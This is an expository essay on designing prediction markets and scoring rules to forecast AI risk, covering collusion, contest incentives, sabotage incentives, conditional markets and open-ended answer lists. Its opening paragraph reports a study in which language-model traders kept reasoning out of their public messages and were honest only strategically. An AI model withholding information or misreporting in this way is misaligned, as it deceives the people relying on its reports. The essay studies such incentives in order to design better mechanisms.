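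AI traders also withhold information, though not very skilfully so far. In the markets in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, eight language models from January 2026 or earlier could post public messages and keep private notes. In 99% of markets, their public messages were on average shorter than their private notes and left out much of the reasoning. The models became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the game were about to end, even in nine-round games. They didn't become more truthful at their own last turn, when they had nothing to lose by being honest, but newer models may plan better.

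Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, show that experts in their model are guaranteed to report honestly and without delay if they report in a fixed order, if each reports only once and influences the others only through that report, and if none expects to lose by learning from the others. A sponsor could impose the first two conditions, but would give up later corrections. Ghoneim and Williamson also design markets that need none of the three conditions, and calculate the smallest increase in the sponsor's worst-case loss that makes this possible.

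### Collusion

Suppose a sponsor pays two experts separately by the quadratic rule, 1 minus the squared error. One believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the other believes 60%. If they report honestly, they receive 1.20 in total if the event occurs and 1.60 if it doesn't. If both report 40%, these totals rise to 1.28 and 1.68. The experts gain 0.08 in total whether or not the event occurs, and they can agree in advance how to share it.

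The total gain from reporting the average is the sum of the squared distances between the experts' beliefs and that average. Experts who believe 1% and 10% would gain $4.05 this way with b at $1,000. Under the logarithmic rule, they would gain the most by averaging the logarithms of their odds and both reporting 3.2%, which guarantees them a gain of $49.51. The logarithmic rule's sensitivity to small probabilities therefore also makes collusion on rare risks more profitable.

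The sponsor overpays, but losing information is the bigger problem. When both experts report 3.2%, the sponsor can't see their tenfold disagreement, which might have led it to investigate. The sponsor also can't calculate the average of the experts' true beliefs, because they can profit from a range of shared reports. For example, *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes three experts who believe 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, if they all report the same number between 54.6% and 63.7%, they are paid more in total than for honest reports, whatever happens.

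Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that experts who disagree can collude in this way under every strictly proper scoring rule that pays each expert separately. Similar schemes work in market scoring rules, for example when an outsider revises the estimate between two colluders' turns. Chun and Shachter doubted that any payment scheme could both reward honesty and rule out risk-free collusion.

With two experts, a simple scheme both rewards honesty and prevents collusion. Each receives their own score minus the other's, so the payments always total zero. With three or more, two of them can still collude against the rest. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents a scheme that works for any number of experts if reports stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. But its payment formula raises a number to a power that grows as that distance shrinks. For ten experts and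 a minimum report of 0.1%, the power must exceed 6,000. The sponsor would have to promise extremely large payments, or scale them down until most reports earned almost nothing.

Neyman and Roughgarden solved the collusion problem without restricting reports. Each of the m experts receives their own quadratic score, minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average report, minus a small multiple of the probability that this average gave to the outcome that occurred. An expert can't affect the two subtracted terms, so reporting honestly still maximizes their expected payment. A colluding group's total payment depends only on the group's average report, and any change in that average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

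This is an elegant result, but hard to use. With ten experts, (m − 1)² is 81, so an expert's payment depends far more on the other nine than on the expert's own work. It also leaves room for collusion that is merely profitable on average. If all ten believe 50% and agree to report 100%, they will each expect to earn 40 points more than by being honest, on a scale where an expert's own score runs from −1 to 1. In 2024, Neyman still listed as open whether any strictly proper scheme prevents that. In practice, sponsors may do better to keep experts from knowing who else is taking part. (Collusion is a greater danger under peer-based payment, where no outcome checks the reports.)

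### Prize contests

Many forecasting contests add up each contestant's scores and give a prize to whoever has the highest total. Contestants can then gain by misreporting, even if the scoring rule is proper. Suppose ten contestants all believe that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and nine report that. If the tenth reports zero, that contestant has a 99% chance of winning the whole prize.

Asking many questions does not remove the incentive to misreport in a forecasting competition, though organisers often assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. They consider one expert who knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and report 50%. With 32 or more events, the expert wins more often by reporting 30% and 70% than by being honest. The moderate reports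 lower the expert's average score but make the total less variable, which protects the expert's lead. A weaker contestant benefits from a more variable total, and so exaggerates in the hope of a lucky win.

Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will report nearly honestly if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about both the events and the other's reports. These conditions are more likely to hold in a contest of moderate length than in a very long one, where the better forecaster eventually pulls ahead.

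Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen report that a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, drew few forecasts in its first round, after which the organisers began requiring three comments from each participant. A forecaster in the site's top ten said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was "better for me not to share".

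Ranking forecasters by their average advantage over the crowd discourages them from answering questions about rare risks. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows that the event is impossible, reporting zero improves on the crowd's squared error by at most 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 that Sempere and Lawsen regard as typical of good forecasters. A good forecaster would therefore lower their average by answering, and does better to skip the question. Ranking forecasters by their total advantage instead removes this problem.

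A sponsor who wants to give a single prize can let scores determine each contestant's chance of winning it. With n contestants and quadratic scores from 0 to 1, each could win with probability (1/n) × (1 + own score − average of the others' scores). These probabilities add up to 1, and each rises linearly with the contestant's own score, so contestants maximize their chance of winning by reporting honestly. But in a field of ten, a contestant whose score beats the others' average by 0.1 has an 11% chance of winning, only slightly better than the 10% chance in a random draw.

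*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reduces this weakness. One of its mechanisms keeps honest reporting optimal and picks the best forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of events grows, as long as news about one event doesn't change beliefs about the others. Questions about AI risk often don't meet this condition, since one serious accident would change the answers to many of them. Paying every expert according to their score avoids the whole problem.

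### Running out of money

On a yes-or-no question, a trader without enough money moves the estimate towards their belief but stops before reaching it. With three or more outcomes, the trader may move part of the estimate away from their belief. Suppose an LMSR with b = $100 opens at 98% for "no catastrophe", 1% for "cyberattack" and 1% for "other catastrophe". A trader with $5 believes the probabilities are 89.6%, 9% and 1.4%. The best use of the $5 is to buy only cyberattack shares, which raises their price to 5.8%. Because the prices must add up to 100%, the purchase also lowers "other catastrophe" from 1% to 0.95%, although the trader believes its probability is 1.4%.

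*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* proves that no smooth scoring rule avoids this problem for every belief and budget. Traders with different beliefs can also make the same report. In the example, someone who gave "other catastrophe" 0.5% and "cyberattack" 9% would buy the same shares, so nobody could infer the trader's belief from the purchase, even knowing the budget. In the paper's variant with declared budgets, however, every price moves in a straight line towards the trader's belief. The sponsor's loss stays bounded, and traders gain nothing by splitting a trade between several accounts.

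### Causing the event

Some traders can influence the outcome they are betting on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models this with two people who trade through a market scoring rule and then cast the votes that decide the payoffs. In a market on AI risk, someone might buy yes shares and then cause the harm, or skip a safety check that would have prevented it.

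Under the LMSR, all traders together can take at most b ln(1/p) from the sponsor if the event occurs, so this cap also limits how much the sponsor adds to the temptation to cause the event. With a starting price of 1% and b at $100, the cap is $461, and nobody would cause $10 billion of damage for that. But with the b of $12.8 million that would pay for serious research, the cap is about $59 million. A saboteur can also risk much less than they stand to win. With b at $100, one who raises the price from 1% to 50% risks $68.31 to win $391.20.

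The cap limits the sponsor's loss, but not what a saboteur can win from other traders. If the saboteur raises the price from 1% to 10% and sceptics bring it back to 1%, the saboteur can buy again, and each round adds $230.26 to the prize at the sceptics' expense. On an exchange with an order book, the entire prize comes from other traders and has no fixed limit. The cap also doesn't limit profits made elsewhere, such as by betting that a company's shares will fall, or deter people who want to cause harm for other reasons.

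The same market offers very little for preventing a disaster. Someone who buys "no" shares at the opening price of 99% and then prevents the disaster can earn at most $1.01 when b is $100, or about $129,000 when b is $12.8 million. For a 1% risk, the reward for causing the disaster is about 458 times the reward for preventing it.

A sponsor can verify traders' identities, withhold payment until investigators establish the cause of an event, and refuse to pay anyone who contributed to the event. It could also exclude people with control over the systems, but those people often know the most about the risk. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes growing concern about people who use commercial exchanges to bet on events they have a connection to, although Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted such bettors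 for their information.

AI companies have their own reasons to stop employees from trading. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The employee's trades may well have made prices more accurate. A sponsor who wants forecasts from people inside AI companies will probably need the companies' permission, and a company could choose to give it only to employees whose estimates it expects to like.

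## Linked and conditional questions

An engineer at an AI company may know how well its safeguards work without knowing how soon a dangerous capability will arrive, or how much damage would follow if the safeguards failed. Estimates of AI risk therefore often split the event into a chain of steps, which different experts can assess. Suppose the sponsor of the running question starts from three probabilities:

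- AI systems reach a stated dangerous capability before 2031: 40%;
- safeguards fail, if systems reach that capability: 25%;
- the failure does at least $10 billion of damage, if safeguards fail: 10%.

Multiplying them gives 1%, if we ignore other routes to the same damage.

If the sponsor ran unconnected markets on capability, failure and damage, the prices could contradict each other. Damage could trade at 12% and failure at 10%, even though damage requires failure. Similar contradictions occur on Kalshi, where customers can ask dealers for a price on a combination of events. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, found quotes there that implied two events together were more likely than one of them alone. In markets of similar size, the average gap between buying and selling prices was 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single events.

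### One market for every combination

The sponsor can avoid contradictions by running a single LMSR whose outcomes are all the ways the chain could turn out. The table shows the opening prices and the prices after either of two bets by an expert who thinks the opening prices understate the risk of damage.

| Outcome | Opening price | After a bet on damage if safeguards fail | After a bet on damage alone |
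| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capability | 60% | 60% | 59.4% |
| Capability, safeguards hold | 30% | 30% | 29.7% |
| Safeguards fail, no major damage | 9% | 8% | 8.9% |
| Safeguards fail, major damage | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The price of any other event is a sum of these prices. Safeguards fail in the last two rows, so the market opens with a 10% probability of failure and a 10% probability of damage given failure.

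Suppose an expert believes that 20% of failures would do major damage. With b = $100, the expert buys 69.31 shares of failure with major damage and sells 11.78 shares of failure without it. The purchase costs as much as the sale brings in, so the expert pays nothing at first but has to deposit $11.78. If safeguards fail and major damage follows, the expert gains $69.31. If they fail without major damage, the expert loses $11.78. If they never fail, the conditional bet is cancelled and the expert neither gains nor loses money.

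The expert could instead have bought only shares in major damage until their price reached 2%. That would also have raised the price of failure to 10.9% and of the capability to 40.6%, because damage can't happen without both. These increases are reasonable if the expert might know about any of the steps, but wrong if the expert knows only about the last one.

### Hanson's two theorems

Hanson proved that conditional bets under the logarithmic rule are always this tidy. If p is the price before a bet on A given B, and p′ the price after it, then

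p′(B) = p(B),

and for any other event C,

p′(C | A and B) = p(C | A and B),
p′(C | B but not A) = p(C | B but not A),
p′(C | not B) = p(C | not B).

A trade in an LMSR multiplies the price of each outcome by exp(shares bought/b), then rescales the prices so that they add up to 1. A bet on A given B involves no shares in outcomes outside B, and its two sides have a net cost of zero. The prices therefore still add up to 1 without rescaling, so those outside B don't change. Within B, the bet multiplies the prices of all outcomes that include A by one number and the prices of all those that exclude A by another, so the proportions within each group stay the same.

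As a result, conditional bets also preserve judgments that events are unrelated. In Hanson's example, someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. The bet doesn't change the market's probability of rain on Monday. If prices implied before the bet that Monday's weather doesn't help predict Wednesday's once Tuesday's is known, they still imply it afterward.

His second theorem is that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule leaves the probability of the condition unchanged when an expert revises a conditional probability. Under the quadratic rule, a specialist in one link would change other experts' estimates for the other links. For example, an expert who raised the chance of damage given failure from 10% to 20% would also raise the chance of failure from 10% to about 10.6%, despite taking no position on it.

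### What the combinations cost

With the same b, the sponsor's largest expected loss is no greater in one market on all the combinations of answers than in separate markets on each question. That loss is b times the entropy of the opening prices. The entropy of several answers together can't exceed the sum of their separate entropies, because learning one answer can't, on average, make the others more uncertain. With b = $100, separate markets on capability, failure and damage, opening at 40%, 10% and 1%, have a largest expected loss of $105.41 in total, compared with $93.05 for the combined market. The two figures would be equal if the three events were unrelated.

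This result concerns the expected loss. The maximum loss can be larger for either the combined market or the separate markets. In the chain, the combined market can lose at most $460.52, while the separate markets could lose $782.40 if all three events happened. But suppose a sponsor gives each of two AI systems a 50% chance of failing a test, and a 0.1% chance that the first fails alone. Two separate markets could lose $138.63, while the combined market could lose $690.78 if the first failed alone.

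The exponential growth in losses that Rana and colleagues describe, as the number of events increases, applies to sponsors who fund each combination of outcomes separately. Twenty yes-or-no questions have over a million combinations, but a single LMSR that starts them all at equal prices can lose at most $1,386 with b = $100.

The money is spread unevenly over the chain, however, because a bet on a later link counts only if the earlier steps happen.

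| Link | Chance that a bet counts | Largest expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 100% | $67.30 |
| Failure, given capability | 40% | $22.49 |
| Damage, given failure | 10% | $3.25 |

The expert who corrected the last link from 10% to 20% expects to earn only 44 cents, a tenth of what the same correction would earn if safeguards were certain to fail. A sponsor who cares most about the last link would have to pay for forecasts on it separately, with a much larger b.

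### Computing the prices

The program also has to compute its prices, and the number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each added yes-or-no question. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proves that LMSR pricing is "#P-hard" even if experts can bet only on two events joined by "or", or only on two joined by "and". This means that a fast way to price these bets would give a fast way to solve every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting a puzzle's solutions. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding out whether there are any.

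The proof uses market prices to count the solutions to a logic puzzle. The puzzle has n yes-or-no unknowns and k conditions, each of the form "this or that". For each condition, a trader buys enough shares to multiply the weight of every combination that satisfies it by 2ⁿ. A combination that satisfies all k conditions then has a weight of 2ᵏⁿ. If the puzzle has any solutions, all the other combinations together weigh less than one solution. Anyone who can compute the prices can find the total weight, and dividing it by 2ᵏⁿ and rounding down then gives the number of solutions.

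A chain is easy to handle because each step depends directly on only the one before. A Bayesian network stores just these direct links, so a chain of 20 yes-or-no events needs 39 probabilities instead of over a million. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) works out which bets leave such a network's structure intact, so the program can keep using it. A bet that connects two distant events may add a link and slow every later calculation.

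Other designs accept approximate prices or rely on hard cases being rare. *ParlayMarket* keeps one number for each event and one for each pair of events. This would fail on the earlier example of two companies whose AI agents clash unless both use the same version of a protocol. If each version is equally likely, any two of the three facts (the first company's version, the second's, and whether the agents clash) are unrelated, so a model built from pairs would put the chance of a clash at 50% even when both versions are known. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) uses general-purpose optimisation software to remove contradictions between prices. It reports that this was practical on real betting data, although the worst case remains #P-hard.

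### SciCast

The largest test of linked questions was SciCast, a public market on science and technology that George Mason University ran with money from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. SciCast had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015, *SciCast*). It followed DAGGRE, a market on foreign events with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*).

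The software priced bets with a Bayesian network. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) say in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that their methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with over 10,000. Users could add links between questions, but had to place a minimum bet, which was higher for links that needed more computation.

The team also found ways to reduce deposits, which helps sceptics about rare risks. Suppose an expert thinks the risk of damage is 1% rather than 2%, regardless of which of five years a capability first arrives in, and makes a conditional bet for each year. With b = $100, each bet could lose $69.31, but at most one will count because the capability can first arrive in only one year. A program that treats the bets separately would require a deposit of $346.57, while one that checks the expert's balance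 in every possible outcome would require only $69.31.

Most users played for points. Activity spiked sharply when the team made small payments for it, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014, the team tried rewarding accuracy by offering the top 15 participants $2,250 each to spend at Amazon and the next 135 participants $225 each. As in other forecasting contests, prizes based on rank can reward participants for misreporting their probabilities.

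The publicity overstates the evidence on accuracy. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) reports that the method improved on a simple average by 40%, but that result came from an earlier two-year test on geopolitical questions. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* cites independent testing in which SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%", which is a best case. Neither figure separates the benefit of linking questions from the benefit of using a market at all.

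### The risk under a policy is not the policy's effect

A regulator can badly misjudge the effect of a new AI rule by taking it to be the difference between the market price of damage if the rule is adopted and the price if it is not, even if both prices are perfectly accurate.

Suppose legislators are much more likely to adopt the rule if AI systems turn out to be dangerous, and the rule always halves the risk.

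| Danger | Chance | Chance of adoption | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20% | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| Low | 80% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The rule has a 26% chance of adoption, and most of that chance comes from cases where the danger is high. The correct price of damage is therefore 1.45% given adoption and 0.50% given no adoption. The rule seems to nearly triple the risk because its adoption is evidence of danger. The regulator would be helped by prices for the risk if the rule were adopted whatever the danger, which is 0.56%, and the risk if it were never adopted, which is 1.12%.

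The sponsor could add a question on the level of danger and compare prices within each level, which would show that adoption lowers the risk from 4% to 2% when the danger is high and from 0.4% to 0.2% when it is low. But this works only if the market covers everything that influences both the decision and the damage, and it may not, because legislators may act on secret briefings. Deciding by lottery would also solve the problem, since adoption would then not depend on the danger.

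### When the sponsor acts on the prices

In 1999 Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which a sponsor opens a conditional market for each possible action. The sponsor takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. If it chooses using only the final prices, its choice adds no information about the danger to those prices. But experts who bet earlier still have to consider that the sponsor may adopt a rule because later experts brought bad news.

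Another problem is that the sponsor sees the outcome only of the action it takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company picks wind, cancels the bets on solar and pays the expert nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to profit from having corrected the solar forecast. The false claim about wind costs the expert nothing, because the company cancels the bets on wind. Similarly, an expert who finds a flaw in one of two AI safeguards may profit only if the regulator adopts the flawed one.

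With a single expert, a suitable payment rule can prevent this. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe all the proper scoring rules for this situation, for any method the sponsor uses to choose an action. If the sponsor always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success, p, one such rule pays 2p − p² for success and −p² for failure. An honest expert expects to earn p², which is highest for the best action. The expert has no reason to be accurate about the rejected actions, but the sponsor may not mind.

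The rule fails in a market, where each expert also owes the previous report's score. That amount depends on which action the sponsor chooses, so experts have a reason to influence the choice. Chen and Kash show that choosing at random doesn't fix this by itself. In one of their examples, the sponsor chooses between two actions with odds proportional to their forecast chances of success, 80% and 70%. An expert who agrees with both numbers expects to earn the most by changing them to 75% and 75%, so the forecasts no longer show which action is more likely to succeed.

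Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a market can strictly reward honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The sponsor can then divide each payment by the probability it gave to the action it chose. If an action has a 1% chance, forecasts about it are scored about one time in a hundred, but the payments are multiplied by 100. The expected payment is the same as if the sponsor always tested that action, so experts gain nothing by trying to influence the sponsor's choice.

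The sponsor's maximum loss grows without limit as the chance of taking the action approaches zero. For a market that opens at a 1% risk with b = $100, the maximum loss is $461 if the sponsor is certain to take the action and $46,052 if the chance of taking it is 1%. With b = $12.8 million, enough to pay for serious research, the maximum loss would rise from $59 million to $5.9 billion. Experts' deposits would also grow a hundredfold.

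The sponsor must also be willing to carry out the draw. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower of two developers isn't credible. A regulator would find it much harder to defend releasing a model that experts consider dangerous, even one time in a hundred, to get honest forecasts. Random choice is more realistic for small, reversible decisions, such as which of two monitoring tools to try first.

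*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a sponsor that always follows the expert's recommendation. The sponsor can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and about that action's expected value to the sponsor. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. For instance, an expert paid under the quadratic rule would rather recommend an action that is certain to end badly than a better one with ten equally likely outcomes.

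The payments that work amount to selling the expert shares in the sponsor's project at a rising price. The expert buys until the price reaches what they think a share is worth, which reveals the expected value. Because they now own shares, they also want the project to succeed. If the sponsor cares only about whether a catastrophe happens, the sponsor can work out its probability from the expected value. This doesn't work when the sponsor also counts the benefits of releasing a model, because the sponsor can't separate the benefits from the risk using the expected value alone.

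When several experts could each hold information that changes the decision, the sponsor can't let any of them profit from the project's failure by betting against it. This removes the financial incentive to cause a disaster, but it also rules out ordinary "yes" shares that pay out if a catastrophe happens. The sponsor also can't pay experts according to how far they move the estimate. If two experts' evidence implies the same expected value for the sponsor, both must expect the same payment, even if one's evidence overturns the decision and the other's changes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each expert's payment on how much the sponsor would have paid in advance to learn what that expert knows.

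## Outcomes that cannot all be listed in advance

A yes-or-no question has only two possible outcomes, but a sponsor who asks "What will cause the first AI event doing $10 billion of damage?" has to write a list of possible causes. Suppose the rules require a judge to name the one cause that contributed most to the damage, and the sponsor cancels every bet if no such event happens before 2031. At most one answer can then win, but the judge may name a cause that isn't on the list.

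No list written today can rule that out, because the possible causes depend on what AI systems can do by 2030 and where people use them. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important forecasting questions often involve "unknown unknowns", possibilities that nobody anticipated and that are hard to list.

An answer called "Other" makes any list complete, but people can easily underestimate its probability. If a list names five causes and omits 50, and each named cause is ten times as likely as each omitted one, "Other" has a 50% chance of being correct.

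### What an endless list costs

A sponsor could try to include every cause that anyone might describe. Each description is a finite string of letters, so a program could in principle put them all in an endless numbered list. *Betting on the Real Line*, by Gao, Chen and Pennock, shows that the LMSR has no cap on its loss when the list of answers is infinite. With N equally likely answers the cap is b ln N, which grows without limit as N grows. Unequal starting prices don't help, because the loss on an answer that starts at price p can reach b ln(1/p), and infinitely many positive prices can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero.

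The expected loss can still be modest. Suppose the first cause starts at 1/2, the second at 1/4, the third at 1/8 and so on. The loss on cause i can reach i × b ln 2, which with b = $100 is $69.31 for the first cause and $1,386 for the twentieth. But the twentieth has only about a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Weighting each loss by its probability gives

b ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2b ln 2,

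or $138.63.

If each cause is three quarters as likely as the one before it, rather than half as likely, the expected loss can reach 4b ln 2, or $277.26. Some starting probabilities shrink so slowly that even the expected loss is infinite, for example when the probability of cause i is proportional to 1/[i(ln i)²] from the second cause onwards. A sponsor with a fixed reserve therefore has to end the list. Naming the first nine causes and grouping the rest under "Other", with a starting probability of 1/512, caps the loss at 9b ln 2, or $623.83.

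The quadratic rule's loss stays bounded however long the list is, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a variant by Agrawal and colleagues could handle an infinite list. The variant sets a price to zero when it would otherwise go negative. With the same starting prices and b = $100 in Hanson's scaling, the sponsor could lose at most $66.67. But if someone spent about $1 on two shares in the first cause, the prices of the ninth cause and every later one would drop to zero. The sponsor would save money, but readers could no longer use the prices to distinguish between unusual dangers.

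### Sharing the pot

Gao and colleagues find that another design, the dynamic parimutuel market, can take an infinite list of separate answers and still cap the sponsor's loss. In ordinary parimutuel betting, as at a racetrack, the winners divide the money that everyone staked. The dynamic version adds a price for each answer that rises as people buy it. If qᵢ is the number of shares in answer i, the total money in the market is

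C = κ√(q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …),

where κ sets the scale of prices. A buyer pays the increase in C. At the end, each share in the winning answer pays C/qᵢ instead of a fixed $1.

The price formula doesn't work when there are no shares, so the sponsor has to buy some to open the market. The most the sponsor can lose is what those shares cost, because all the other money comes from traders.

Suppose κ is $1 and the sponsor opens with 72 shares in "cyberattack" and 96 in "financial crash", which cost $120. An expert thinks of a new danger, an error in AI software that runs a power grid, and buys 50 shares in that answer. C rises from $120 to $130, so the expert pays $10. If the judge names the grid error and nobody else has traded, the expert collects the whole $130. The sponsor didn't need to list the grid error beforehand, since the program can start tracking an answer when someone first buys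 it.

A share never costs more than κ, and a winning share never pays less than κ, so people who bet on the right cause can't lose money. Their profit depends on what others do later. If someone buys another 950 grid shares after reading the news, each winning share pays only about $1.01. The first expert's profit falls from $120 to about $40, and the latecomer makes about $80.

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, used payouts of this kind for questions that let users add answers. On its help page, Manifold advised closing such markets before the outcome became definite, so that late traders couldn't take the early bettors' profits. A sponsor can't time a market to close just before a sudden catastrophe, but it could cancel trades made after the catastrophe began.

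The prices are also harder to read as probabilities. In the example, the grid shares' last price was about 38 cents. If nobody trades again, that price is fair when the probability is 50²/130², or 15%. Traders who expect others to buy the same shares later need a higher probability to justify the same price.

The guarantee for correct bettors fails when the answer can be any number in a range. Suppose people bet on how much damage the event does, between $10 billion and $20 billion, and the sponsor spends $100 on shares spread evenly over that range. One trader pays $5.12 for 10 shares in "$10 billion to $15 billion". Another then buys 1,000 shares in a range within it that is only $100 million wide, so the shares are cheap. If the damage falls in the narrow range, both traders are right, but 1,110 shares now divide a pot of $152.48. The first trader gets back $1.37 and loses $3.75. Gao and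 colleagues show that setting a minimum width for bets guarantees a minimum payout per share, but a share can still cost more than that minimum.

### Splitting "Other"

A sponsor who prefers the LMSR can start with a short list and divide "Other" whenever someone identifies a new cause. If the market opens with "cyberattack" at 35%, "financial crash" at 25% and "Other" at 40%, and the sponsor then lists the grid error at 10%, "Other" falls to 30%.

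One share of "Other" would have paid $1 if the winning cause was neither a cyberattack nor a financial crash. To preserve that payout, the program must replace the share with one share in the grid error and one in the smaller "Other". The old share was worth 40 cents, and the new ones are worth 10 cents and 30 cents. If the program left the holder with only the smaller "Other", someone who had bet on an unlisted danger would lose a quarter of their stake's value because a plausible one had been identified.

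The program also adjusts its count of imaginary shares so that the two new prices add up to the old price of "Other". With b = $100, the grid error starts with 138.6 fewer shares than the old "Other" had, and the new "Other" starts with 28.8 fewer. No other price changes, and the market behaves from then on as if the grid error had been on the list from the start.

The sponsor's possible loss does change. The table assumes that the split takes place before any trading.

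| Winning cause | Price before | Largest loss before | Price after | Largest loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 35% | $104.98 | 35% | $104.98 |
| Financial crash | 25% | $138.63 | 25% | $138.63 |
| Grid error | (in Other) | $91.63 | 10% | $230.26 |
| Anything else | 40% | $91.63 | 30% | $120.40 |

If the grid error wins, the sponsor can now lose up to 2.30b instead of 0.92b. The largest expected loss, given that an event occurs, rises by $22.49. Splitting "Other" later has the same effect on the worst case. If trading had already raised "Other" to 60% and the sponsor then gave a quarter of that to the grid error, the sponsor could still lose up to 2.30b if the grid error won, including what it had already lost on "Other".

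Each further split raises the maximum loss. If every new answer takes a quarter of the probability remaining in "Other", the loss on the tenth can reach 4.89b. A sponsor should therefore decide in advance how far it will split "Other". With a reserve of 5b, it must refuse any split that would give an answer an effective starting probability below 0.67%.

Alternatively, the sponsor could leave "Other" whole and open a linked market on each new danger, with half the b of the market before it. The first would be on whether the cause is the grid error, given that it is in "Other". The next would be on another danger, given that the cause is in "Other" and is not the grid error. If each new danger again starts with a quarter of the probability left in "Other", the total loss never exceeds 1.61b, however many dangers people name. "Other" keeps its original meaning, so nobody's shares need converting.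 But experts have less reason to study each new danger than the last, because b falls from $100 to about 10 cents by the tenth.

### Who adds an answer

*create-answer-cpmm.ts*, a file in Manifold's source code, applies the fair rule for splitting. Anyone who holds "yes" shares in "Other" keeps them and receives the same number in the new answer for free. A "no" share in "Other" was a bet that one of the answers already listed would win, so the code converts it into one "yes" share in each of those answers. The code also cancels standing offers to trade "Other", because traders made them with the old definition in mind.

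Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes a different approach, in which the exchange opens a question with named outcomes, some unnamed placeholders such as "Person A", and "Other". When a new possibility emerges, Polymarket assigns it a placeholder, which narrows the definition of "Other". Somebody who owned only "Other" loses their claim on the new outcome, and Polymarket warns customers not to trade it directly. They can still bet on an unnamed outcome by buying "no" shares in every named one, which together pay most if none of the named outcomes wins. But on an AI-risk question, the price of "Other" may be what a regulator most wants to know, and few people will trade it if the exchange tells them not to.

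Polymarket decides when to assign a placeholder. On Manifold, the person who asks a question chooses whether to allow new answers and whether others may add them. Letting anyone add answers brings in more ideas but also many duplicates. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a blog post, describes a market on why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, in which users added both "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". Even after the list had stabilized, most of the leading answers gave much the same explanation. If only one answer could win, the judge would also have to choose between two descriptions of the same cause.

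A sponsor can reduce these problems by reviewing the wording of each proposal. The sponsor should also state that a new answer covers only causes that would otherwise have counted as "Other". For example, if the new answer "grid error" included sabotage by hackers, adding it would take value from people who had already bought "cyberattack".

### What naming a danger earns

Under an LMSR, someone who proposes a new danger as an answer profits only by trading that answer before others do. According to Manifold's FAQ, the first person to bet on an answer generally gets the best odds.

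Suppose the grid error opens at 10% and the proposer believes that 20% is right. With b = $100, the proposer can expect to earn $4.44 from correcting the price if an event occurs. But the sponsor cancels all bets if no event occurs, and the chance of an event in the running example is only 1%, so the proposer's expected earnings are about 4 cents. For the same idea to earn an expected $50,000, b would have to be about $113 million, and the sponsor would need about $260 million in reserve.

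The opening price matters as much as b. If the sponsor opens an absurd danger at 10% when its real chance is 1%, anyone can expect to make $7.13 by betting against it, again assuming an event occurs. People could then profit by proposing dangers they don't believe in. If proposers could set the opening price, they would set it very low and buy at the sponsor's expense.

Manifold deters frivolous proposals by charging for each new answer and adding the fee to the money available for trading. A formula sets the new answer's opening price. Suppose the pool for "Other" holds 150 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, which makes its price 40%, and the fee is 25 units of play money. The code first prices the new answer at 25% and leaves "Other" at 40%, then lowers all the prices until they add up to 100%. The 25% and 40% depend on the fee and the pool, not on how plausible the new answer is. Adding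 an answer lowers the prices of the existing ones, even though nobody has learned anything about them.

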